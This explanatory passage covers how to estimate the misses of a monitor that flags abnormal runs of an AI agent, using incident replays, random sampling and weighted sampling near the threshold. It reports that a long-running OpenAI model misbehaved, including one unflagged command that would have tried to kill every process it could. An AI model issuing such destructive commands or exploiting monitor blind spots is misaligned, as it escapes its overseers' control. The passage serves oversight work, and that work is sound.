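Reviewing alarms measures precision, but not how many abnormal runs raised no alarm. One way to estimate misses is to replay known incidents. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, but it timed out. That miss is minor if severity is rated by what happened, but might not be if it is rated by what could have happened. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, and it only covers faults that someone has already found.

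To find other misses, someone has to read runs that the monitor did not flag. If a random sample of $r$ of the $U$ unflagged runs contains $m$ abnormal ones, the estimated number of misses is $U \times m / r$. This works when faults are fairly common. In the 1,000-run example from the first section, 4 of the 935 unflagged runs were abnormal, so a sample of 200 would typically contain about one of them and give an estimate of about 5 misses.

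A random sample is much less informative when faults are rare. The detector in the 10-million-run example misses 37 abnormal runs, or one in every 270,000 that it doesn't flag. A team that read 10,000 unflagged runs at random would find no abnormal runs 96% of the time. It could then say only that the miss rate is probably below 0.03%, which is compatible with nearly 3,000 missed runs.

Teams can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold or among runs with destructive actions, and weighting the results. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 20,000 runs just below the threshold and find two with faults, each reviewed run represents 20 runs, so the estimate for that group is 40 faulty runs. Part of the sample should still be random, because a fault whose activations look normal can score anywhere in the normal range.
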